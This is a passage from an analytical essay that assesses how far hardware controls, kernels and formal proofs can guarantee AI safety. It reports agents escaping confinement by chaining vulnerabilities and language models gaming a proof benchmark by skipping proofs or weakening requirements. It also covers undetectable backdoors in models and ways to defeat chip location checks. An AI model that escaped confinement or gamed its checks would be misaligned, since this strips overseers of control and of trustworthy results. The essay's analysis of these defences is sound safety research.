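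A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem nearer, so a slow reply doesn't prove where the chip is. Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Singapore. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in ten milliseconds, the chip is not in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in either country, and the burden of proof has to fall on its owner.

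Each landmark gives a disk on the map that must contain the chip, so several landmarks narrow its location to the area where all the disks overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this method to check cloud companies' claims about where their chips are. A claimed location outside even one disk is false. Busy networks and indirect routes only make the disks larger, so they can weaken the test but cannot make it reject a true location.

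This holds only if the landmark uses the speed of light, because no cable can carry a signal faster than that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes estimating distance from the delay instead, and notes that the relation between them varies with the route and with congestion. Such an estimate is more precise, but a smuggler could use unusually fast private cables to make a chip seem to be somewhere else, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

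Satellite positioning lacks this protection. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals, which anyone with a transmitter can drown out with false ones. The owner of a smuggled chip controls everything around the receiver, including its antenna. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds delay-based methods much harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a "geofenced" AI whose chip would read its position from a GPS module, and wrote that this could provably guarantee non-proliferation. That design does not meet their own standard of proof, though a chip that needed quick replies from a landmark would come closer.

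The timing proves only that something holding the chip's secret key was nearby. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on a cheap computer in Singapore and take the chip to Shanghai. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a secure processor to enforce rules on AI chips, therefore calls for stronger physical protection for the key. Whoever controls the landmark must also be honest, since they can report any delay they like.

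Every extra tenth of a millisecond the chip takes to compute its reply also adds 15 kilometres to the bound. Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a solution in 1993. The landmark sends a single random bit, and the device immediately returns a bit that depends on it, leaving the slow cryptography until afterwards. A device that is too far away has to reply before the landmark's bit arrives, so it has to guess, and it is right half the time. Its chance of guessing correctly in all of 30 rounds is less than one in a billion.

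Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype of the scheme on H100s. They estimate that a full version would cost under $1 million for the chips' built-in software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. They add that chips cannot reply while in transit or in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), however, concludes that the H100's protection against reinstalling older, weaker software is probably not secure enough, so the scheme could need new chips.

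NVIDIA introduced its own location service in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 chips and that NVIDIA would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use it. NVIDIA did not explain in the announcement how the service measures location, but Avellar and Grunewald say it uses communication delays between the chips and NVIDIA's servers.

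The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA privately told him it could meet them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

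Supporters of these checks ask for much less than a strong proof. Jacob Feldgoise, interviewed by Tavenner about a Georgetown University study he co-wrote, wants the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. His team found that only timing and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inspectors can also be fooled by replica servers, which could not answer a landmark without the key. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment alleging that smugglers displayed non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers.

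If the landmark is honest and has a good clock, the claim that whatever replied is within a certain distance meets the strong standard. The claim that a particular chip is within that distance also depends on the chip's key remaining secret.

### Chips that enforce rules

A chip in the right country can still run a dangerous program. Tegmark and Omohundro want the hardware itself to refuse.

Their starting point is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. He and Peter Lee tried it on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages a computer accepts. Whoever wrote a filter attached a proof that it would access only permitted memory. The operating system checked the proof once, then ran the filter at full speed without further checks.

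Tegmark and Omohundro would have the chip require a proof before running any program. The chip would work out from the code what the proof has to establish, check the proof, and refuse to run the program if the check failed. If the check succeeded, the chip could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, a short number computed from the code, to avoid repeating the check next time.

They compare such a chip to a law of nature, writing that it could no more run forbidden code than our universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is fair for a program, which cannot rewire the chip it runs on, but not for a person with physical access to the chip. Conservation of energy applies to every machine, whereas a chip is certain to block forbidden code only if it was made correctly and nobody has altered it.

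A neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are data to the chip, and the code mostly multiplies and adds them. A proof that this code never accesses forbidden memory holds whether the weights belong to a translator or to a model that designs pathogens. A specification that distinguished the two would have to cover what the weights make the program do. This is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro expect to replace most networks with ordinary code.

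A "mortal AI" is a program with an expiry date. The chip compares the date with its own clock and does not run the program once the date has passed. No law of physics prevents old code from running, so this check depends on the clock, which an owner might try to stop, slow down or set back. To prevent this, the chip could request the time from a trusted server, sending a random number that the signed answer must repeat so that nobody can replay an old answer. It could also burn out a tiny fuse after each hour of use and stop when none are left, since software cannot restore a burnt fuse.

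Permission tokens work like a prepaid meter. Tegmark and Omohundro credit the idea of a "crypto drip" to the physicist Anthony Aguirre:

1. A regulator signs a message that allows a particular chip to do a certain amount of computing, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip checks the signature and confirms that it has not used the token before.
3. The chip counts down as it works, and stops at zero unless another token has arrived.

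If the tokens also expire quickly, the regulator can shut down every chip that depends on them by no longer sending them. An AI might block the signal that an ordinary off switch needs, but blocking the tokens would shut down the AI itself. With tokens that last an hour, the shutdown takes up to an hour, which may be too long if an attack is already under way.

The regulator's signing key then becomes a target. Anyone who steals it can issue unlimited tokens, as can anyone who persuades or bribes its holder. The risk of persuasion and bribery led Omohundro to distrust human approval. The regulator could divide the key so that, for example, any five of nine officials must cooperate to use it. A failure at the regulator would also stop every chip, including those in hospitals.

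All of these devices contain secrets or counters that an owner could try to reach with a drill, so they need tamper detection. A typical design wraps the circuit in a mesh of fine wires and keeps the key in memory that needs constant power. Breaking the mesh makes the device erase the key. The device must also detect extreme cold, because some kinds of memory hold their contents longer when frozen. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that such sensors detect every physically possible attack. They admit that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that a device that erases itself when disturbed is easy to sabotage.

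The table separates what each mechanism takes from physics, from cryptographic assumptions and from manufacture.

| Mechanism | Physics | Cryptography | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-checking chip | A program cannot rewire its own chip | No two programs anyone can find share a fingerprint | The checker is correct, and there is no other way to load code |
| Expiry date | A crystal vibrates at a known rate, or a fuse stays burnt | Nobody can forge a signed time | Nobody can stop the clock or bypass the fuse |
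| Permission tokens | No token arrives without a carrier | Nobody can forge a signed token | The counter cannot go back, and the chip stops at zero |
| Tamper detection | A fully erased key leaves nothing in the memory to read | Data is unreadable without the key | The sensors notice every intrusion in time |

The cryptographic assumptions are strong but unproven, and a large quantum computer could forge the most common kinds of digital signature. The guarantees are weakest for manufacture. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack from 2016 in which a chip factory secretly adds one small capacitor. Each time the chip runs a certain rare instruction, the capacitor charges slightly, and when it is full, the attacker gains control of the chip. Ordinary tests would almost never run the instruction often enough to reveal the attack.

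Parts of the scheme have existed for years. Phones and games consoles refuse to run unapproved programs, but the signature they check shows who approved a program without proving anything about what it does. Since the 1990s, banks have used IBM security modules that erase their keys when somebody drills into them. Tegmark and Omohundro also point to secure areas in Apple's and Intel's processors. In 2025, however, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted the key an Intel server uses to prove its identity, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel replied that its adversary model did not include such physical attacks.

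No AI chip on the market is known to require a safety proof or tokens from a regulator. NVIDIA has stressed that its location service contains no "kill switch" (Wccftech, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, 2025). Customers would have reason to avoid a chip that a foreign government could turn off.

### A verified kernel around the AI

People can already isolate software with the seL4 kernel. A program can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel issues and no program can forge. The kernel checks the program's capabilities on each request. The developers have proved that a program cannot change data it has no permission to change.

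Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether anyone could write the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its job requires, as a formal specification. seL4's proof can show that an AI agent has only the access its policy allows, but people still have to decide what access the agent's job requires. If the policy lets the agent send messages to a server with a security hole, the kernel can deliver an attack on that server and still meet its specification. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 by chaining several vulnerabilities, and a verified kernel could have removed only those in the kernel.

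In practice, large AI models run mainly on graphics processors, which have their own memory and unverified software and can often read and write the main memory directly. seL4's proofs assume that such devices are harmless or absent. Engineers can restrict a device's memory access with extra hardware, but they then have to trust that hardware.

Isolation by a verified kernel is therefore the best example here of a mathematical proof about something people use, but it does not meet the strong standard. The theorem covers thousands of lines of code, and no law of physics makes the processor behave as the theorem's model assumes.

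### How the five compare

Cutting the power relies most on physical law, since an inspector only has to find the energy sources. Location comes second because the speed of light fixes the distance, but the chip's identity depends on a key. The one-way link is third because its physical argument covers only a single fibre, and the builders have to seal everything else. Tegmark and Omohundro's devices come fourth, since only a few of their parts, such as the burnt fuse, rely on physics. The kernel is last because its guarantee rests almost entirely on mathematics and assumptions about construction.

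The order is very different if we assume each guarantee holds and rank them by how much safety they provide. Location provides the least, because a chip in Singapore can run the same model as a chip in Shanghai, and its user can be anywhere with an internet connection. The one-way link would make it much harder to steal a model or control it from outside, provided the rest of the room was sealed. The kernel would keep an AI out of files and networks that its policy does not mention. Chips that run only proven code could in principle provide the most, because their specification could include any requirement that people can state precisely. Cutting the power makes a machine harmless, but it also stops the machine from doing useful work.

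The two rankings differ because physical laws limit quantities such as energy and distance, but most harm depends on what a computation means to the people who use it. For example, a dangerous answer and a helpful one can use the same amount of energy and travel through the same optical fibre.

Designers can still strengthen one mechanism with another. For example, the circuit that checks permission tokens could control a relay in the power cable, so that a spring opens the relay and cuts the power when the tokens stop. The AI's software could not then keep the machine running, although a person with access to the cable could bypass the relay with a piece of wire.

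## Model behaviour tested against the strong standard

A guarantee about a model's answers has to begin with a theorem about the network's arithmetic, because no law of physics prevents a computer from printing a particular sentence. Physics matters only for the chip that does the arithmetic. Theorems about the arithmetic are easiest to prove for small networks and narrow ranges of inputs.

### A bound on a network's output

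A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values by 0 and leaves other values alone. Here is a network with two inputs and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − 1)

Suppose x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3. We want to prove that y never reaches 1.

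1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. It is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged.
2. The difference x₂ − 1 lies between −0.9 and −0.7. It is always negative, so ReLU turns it into 0.
3. Adding the two results puts y between 0.1 and 0.5, so it never reaches 1.

The proof covers infinitely many inputs. It was easy because neither neuron switched on or off within the range. If x₂ could rise to 1.2, both neurons would be on for some inputs and off for others, and we might have to consider four cases. With n neurons that switch, there can be up to 2^n cases.

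Verification programs avoid most of these cases by calculating rough bounds first, then dividing the range of inputs only where the bounds are too loose. No known method is fast for every network. One set of test problems turns each logic puzzle into a network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

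Researchers have compared their verification programs in a competition every year since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test networks with a few hundred to 138 million parameters (the numbers set in training). The largest is an image classifier, and its easiest tasks let only one pixel of the picture change. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only about 70,000 parameters because their makers kept them small enough to verify. In 2023, Tegmark put a large language model at about a trillion parameters, about 14 million times as many as these transformers have.

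One group of 45 small networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, computes which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, so researchers can state requirements that cover whole ranges of flight conditions. The first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, the organizers allowed each program 116 seconds per task.

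Accuracy is another constraint. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, trained networks to classify tiny photographs, using methods designed to make proofs easier. He wanted to prove that a network's answer stays correct when every colour value in a photograph changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. One network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly. The competition's leading program proved the property for 66.0% and ran out of time on another 6.6%, after 1,000 seconds each. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design classified 57.2% of the photographs correctly, and the program proved the property for 35.5%.

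### Proofs that rounding can break

Most of these proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. One example, from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), is 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The answer is 1, but a computer using the common 32-bit format gets 0 if it adds first, because it cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. AI chips do many additions in parallel and may vary their order, so a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

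A theorem about exact numbers can be false for the network people run. For example, with exact numbers, the SoftSign function never decreases as its input grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another. When the organizers accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, NeuralSAT, which came second, went from 5 wrong or unsupported answers to 17. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had none under either rule.

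Rounding cannot change the conclusion in our two-neuron example, because 0.5 is so far below 1. Engineers can require a similar margin in larger networks, but they also have to prove that rounding errors don't grow from layer to layer. Szász and colleagues show that a deployed network can differ arbitrarily from its exact version, so no fixed margin is enough for every network. As an alternative, they mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit.

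Users also have to trust the verification program itself. Lean's kernel checks a complete proof, but the competition does not require programs to produce one when they report that a property holds. Kaulen and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal. The goal has become more pressing because Vibecheck, the program that came second in 2026, is largely the work of an AI. Its two makers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

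Model behaviour comes closest to the strong standard with a bound on the output of a small network. On ordinary AI chips, the model adequacy premise fails because the mathematical model leaves out rounding. Fixed-point arithmetic could solve this, but the guarantee would still cover only the inputs in the specification. For image classifiers, these are usually slight variations on particular pictures, so an attacker could use a different picture.

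### Proofs about everything a small model does

A guarantee that covers all of a model's inputs requires a different approach. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues investigated whether proofs become shorter when they use knowledge from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its answers.

Researchers trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can run a transformer on all of them and count the mistakes, which proves how accurate it is. With ten numbers there are more than 10^18 lists, too many for this to be practical.

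A shorter proof uses how the network works. A transformer gives each number in the list a weight, called attention, and a successful network gives the largest number the most weight, then copies it to the output. In outline, a proof can check how much more attention the network gives the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, then work out the worst case for any list. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network gave shorter proofs, and that an explanation closer to what the network does gave tighter bounds.

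The main obstacle was the small leftover effects that no explanation covered. A hundred such effects of size 0.01 will typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. In a large network, allowing for this could make the bound too loose to be useful.

Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to another toy task in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). Their networks combined pairs of rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. For 45% of the networks, they proved an accuracy of at least 95%, about three times faster than by trying every pair. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of networks. A researcher turns an explanation into a program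 that calculates a worst-case bound, and a good explanation gives a tight bound quickly.

These proofs also establish only average accuracy. A network that is right on 99.9% of the lists of four numbers still fails on nearly 17,000 of them, so a proof would have to show 100% accuracy to establish a safety property. For a model the size of a commercial chatbot, the proof itself is missing, since nobody seems to have produced even an average bound of this kind.

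### "Never helps anyone make a weapon"

Companies want their models to refuse to help with weapons. To prove that a model always refuses, someone would first have to define "help" in terms of the model's input and output text.

Researchers have tried something similar with simpler meanings. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns questions to a chatbot about whether it is a robot, and requests for medical advice. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The researchers generate paraphrases and misspellings of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verification programs' task is to prove that the network labels every point in the box correctly.

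This defines "sentences that mean the same" precisely, but the definition differs slightly from the usual one. Somebody could phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also covers only the small network, not the much larger model that turns words into numbers.

Weapons are harder, because whether a text helps depends on who reads it. A description of how a nerve agent affects the body could help a doctor save a patient. Andrew Dickson, the critic who used the Mars lander as an example, makes a similar point about misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know where a user will post its answer.

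A company could avoid the problem by defining "help" as whatever a trained classifier flags. It would then be easy to prove that a simple program withholds every flagged answer, but the proof would still hold if the classifier never flagged anything.

Two results from cryptography suggest that better engineering will not completely solve this problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. The company can give any classifier a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs prepared with a secret key. A customer who can only try inputs and look at the outputs has practically no chance of finding an input that reveals the backdoor, assuming that nobody can forge a secure digital signature.

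Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for one simple kind of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that no computer can efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on similar problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

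It follows that no efficient program can certify honest networks of this kind as free of backdoors without sometimes certifying dishonest ones too. If one could, it could tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out.

This doesn't mean that ordinary models contain such backdoors, or that every hidden behaviour is undetectable. In this construction, the company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. An honest company could take those numbers from a public source and prove that it had used them. That would put the burden of proof on the maker rather than the customer, as proof-carrying code does. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that in some settings, people can remove a backdoor without being able to detect it.

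The other result concerns filters that check what users send to a model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Sarah Ball and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some language models, any filter that does much less computing than the model will fail to distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of time to solve however many processors someone uses. Ball and colleagues also describe a natural setting in which filtering a model's answers is infeasible, again under cryptographic assumptions. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe.

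That conclusion is broader than the theorems. They show that some models defeat all such filters, but not that a particular company's model does. They also don't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, or one that blocks everything outside a short list of permitted questions. The second kind would block many harmless requests, just as hardware that requires proofs would reject some safe programs.

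The property "never helps anyone make a weapon" fails first on specification adequacy, because nobody can state it precisely enough to prove it. Even with a perfect definition, the proof would have to cover every prompt. There are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 word-pieces drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, compared with 16.8 million possible inputs for the toy transformer.

### "Causes no harm to people"

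The hardest property in this series concerns what happens in the world after the model answers. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss an attack with an engineered virus and propose ambitious safeguards at every stage. AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines would run only with a proof of safety.

Dickson used the version of this machine that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which refuses an order if the risk is above a conservative limit. He argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect somebody is to simulate the virus and the whole human body for years. As an example of biologists' progress, he cited a 2022 simulation by researchers at the University of Illinois, which covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes and about two billion atoms.

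By 2025, the Illinois researchers had simulated the bacterium's whole life cycle, which takes about 100 minutes. But a year is more than 5,000 times as long, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them much larger and more complicated than the bacterium. The simulation also tracked chemical reactions using rates from experiments, instead of deriving those rates from the laws of physics.

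A simulation would also need the body's initial state. Dickson cites a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain that scientists at Google helped make in 2024. The map takes up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is about a million times larger than the piece mapped. Another team's 2025 map of part of a mouse's brain also covered about one cubic millimetre.

Dickson is right that nobody will soon simulate a person this way, but he asks for more than a proof needs. As Ammann argued in her reply, a model can support a guarantee by setting safe limits, without predicting exactly what will happen. For example, the DNA machine could refuse to make any sequence that isn't on a list approved by biologists. Proving that its software compares each order with the list is an ordinary verification problem. Inspectors could then check that the machine has no other way to receive instructions.

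This would give a fairly strong proof that the machine makes only approved sequences. Biologists would judge whether those sequences are harmless from experiments and experience. The list would also be of little use to a researcher who wanted to make something new. AI systems can now predict a good deal about unfamiliar molecules, but they learn to do so from data, so their predictions are evidence rather than derivations. Dalrymple and colleagues would put a learned simulator that nobody can inspect near the bottom of their scale.

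The premise of model adequacy fails for "causes no harm to people" because nobody has a model of human bodies and behaviour that includes everything relevant to safety and still permits useful work. The specification would also fail, because people disagree about what counts as harm. For example, they may disagree about whether a drug that cures most patients but injures a few is harmful.

### Replacing the network with verified code

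Tegmark hopes to avoid these difficulties by running verified code instead of the most powerful networks. In his November 2025 talk, he compared such a network to a human expert. If Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than steer the rocket himself.

His demonstration with binary addition shows how this could work. He and Ziming Liu used a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and keeps a memory between steps. It had learned the method taught in school, which starts with the last digits and carries when necessary. In binary the carry is always 0 or 1, so the memory needs only two states. If the next two digits are a and b and the carry is c, the program writes down a digit d and keeps a new carry c′ such that a + b + c = d + 2c′.

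We can prove this correct with an invariant. Let A and B be the values of the digits read so far from the two numbers, S the value of the digits written so far, and k the number of steps the program has taken. The invariant is S + c·2^k = A + B.

1. It holds at the start, because everything is 0.
2. The next step adds a·2^k to A, b·2^k to B and d·2^k to S, and replaces c·2^k by c′·2^(k+1). The right side grows by (a + b)·2^k. The left side grows by (d + 2c′ − c)·2^k, which is the same amount because d + 2c′ = a + b + c.
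3. When the digits run out, the program writes down the last carry, and the result is the sum of the two numbers.

The proof is only about the extracted program, not the network. This is an advantage because the proof doesn't depend on whether the extraction procedure analysed the network correctly. If the procedure had produced a faulty program, the proof would have failed.

Eric Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark and Liu, tested the procedure more widely in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). It extracted working programs for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4, a language model, could not solve by writing programs directly. GPT-4 solved 30 in total. All the tasks had exact right answers and were simple enough for a recurrent network to learn.

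Since then, Tegmark has emphasized vericoding, where a language model writes both the code and the proof. The success rates he cites come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which he co-wrote with Bursuc, Ehrenborg and others. They collected 12,504 formal specifications from existing tests, programming exercises and software manuals, and used language models to translate many of them from one formal language to another. After removing faulty tasks, they gave nine language models more than 2,000 tasks in each language. A model normally had five attempts per task and saw the proof checker's error messages after each failure.

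In the percentages that Tegmark quotes, a task counts as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model did noticeably worse.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model | Large-number arithmetic, solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% | 48% |
| Rust | 44% | 31% | 5% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% | 13% |

The last column covers 62 tasks on numbers too long for a computer's ordinary arithmetic. One is binary addition, the same problem as in Tegmark's demonstration.

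The rise he reports from 68% to 96% in proving existing code correct also needs correcting, because the 68% was one model's score in 2024 and the 96% again combines several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%, which is still a large improvement in about a year.

Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Bursuc and colleagues found that the models wrote programs easily but had trouble with the proofs, and that longer solutions failed more often. Verified systems that people depend on, such as seL4, are far longer.

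These models are at least a year old, and AI systems have since become much better at formal proof, as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, so the benchmark scores probably understate what current models can do. Researchers have also started using more realistic tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark alongside Dalek Bench, where a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing software project. Tegmark's group is working on Signal, which he says will be the first formally verified messaging app.

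### How much of a network's knowledge can become code?

Verified code can replace a network only if the code can do the network's job. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. He points out that cats can't write programs, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. A superintelligence might be able to write down most of what it knows.

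The conjecture is interesting only if "extracted" code means code about which people can state and prove something useful. A neural network is already a program made of additions and multiplications that anyone could copy into Python, but the copy would be as hard to verify as the original.

Some evidence for this is that language models, which could barely program a few years ago, now write long programs and prove theorems about them. But a model can get better at programming without getting better at explaining its other skills, such as recognizing a face or noticing that a sentence sounds rude.

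For years, the chess program Stockfish evaluated positions with rules that experts had written and refined by hand. Its developers then added a small neural network that evaluated positions better, and in 2024 they removed the last of the handwritten rules. Nobody has replaced the network with equally good rules that people can understand. This doesn't refute a conjecture about superintelligence, because the experts were human, but it shows that writing rules for a skill can be harder than training a network to learn it.

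Researchers could test Tegmark's conjecture by training a series of increasingly capable networks on the same skills. They would then extract a program for each skill, or have the network write one, and measure how well the program performed without the network's help. Evidence against the conjecture would include programs falling further behind as the networks improved, or a skill, such as translation, for which every successful program contained another neural network.

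Even if Tegmark is right, the number of skills that can't be extracted as verified code may keep growing. Suppose a network has 1,000 skills and 10% of them can be extracted, while its successor has 10,000 skills and 50% of them can. The extractable share rises fivefold, but the number of skills that only the network has grows from 900 to 5,000. A company would be tempted to deploy the network for those skills.

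Timing is another problem, which Tegmark and Omohundro raise themselves. Humans are the only species that can turn much of their knowledge into explicit instructions, so an AI may need human-level intelligence to do the same. The method might then work only after someone had built the kind of system it was meant to make safe. Their alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's network, as in the addition example, but so far that has worked only on simple tasks.

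In 2023, Tegmark suggested that most of a language model's parameters store facts, and that researchers could separate the facts from a much smaller set of algorithms and prove properties of the algorithms. This would make verification easier, but some of the danger is in the facts. Proving that a program looks up facts correctly does not establish whether it should answer a question about explosives.

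### Whether the specifications say what people meant

Suppose the specification for a list-sorting program is "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Bursuc and colleagues found mistakes like this in their own benchmark when they examined a random sample of the successful solutions by hand. In about 9% of the sample the specification was too weak, and in another 15% the translation from another language had changed the task. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had correctly proved something other than what the original author wanted. The researchers also had to stop the models from cheating. Models sometimes used a command that makes the checker accept a statement without proof, and the researchers blocked them from replacing the requirement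 with one that is always true.

A careful reader could find most of these mistakes, because the specifications were short and everyone agreed on what the programs should do. Specifications for adding numbers are also short and agreed on, and those for encrypting messages largely are. For such programs, verified code can do as well as seL4. The theorem holds, the specification is close to what people want, and the remaining weakness is model adequacy.

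The tasks that made people turn to neural networks are much harder to write a specification for. A hospital that wants a program to find tumours in scans can't define a tumour by pixel brightness. It can only supply thousands of scans that doctors have labelled, and a program that agreed with all the labels could still be wrong about the next patient. Extracting the program's algorithm as readable code might help doctors see how it works, but without a specification there would be no theorem to prove about whether it finds tumours.

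In a general assistant that answers questions about law, medicine or chemistry, engineers could likewise verify many parts, such as the calculator, the database and the code that controls which files the assistant can open. But the part that decides what to tell a user would still lack an adequate specification, whether it ran as a neural network or as a million lines of Python.
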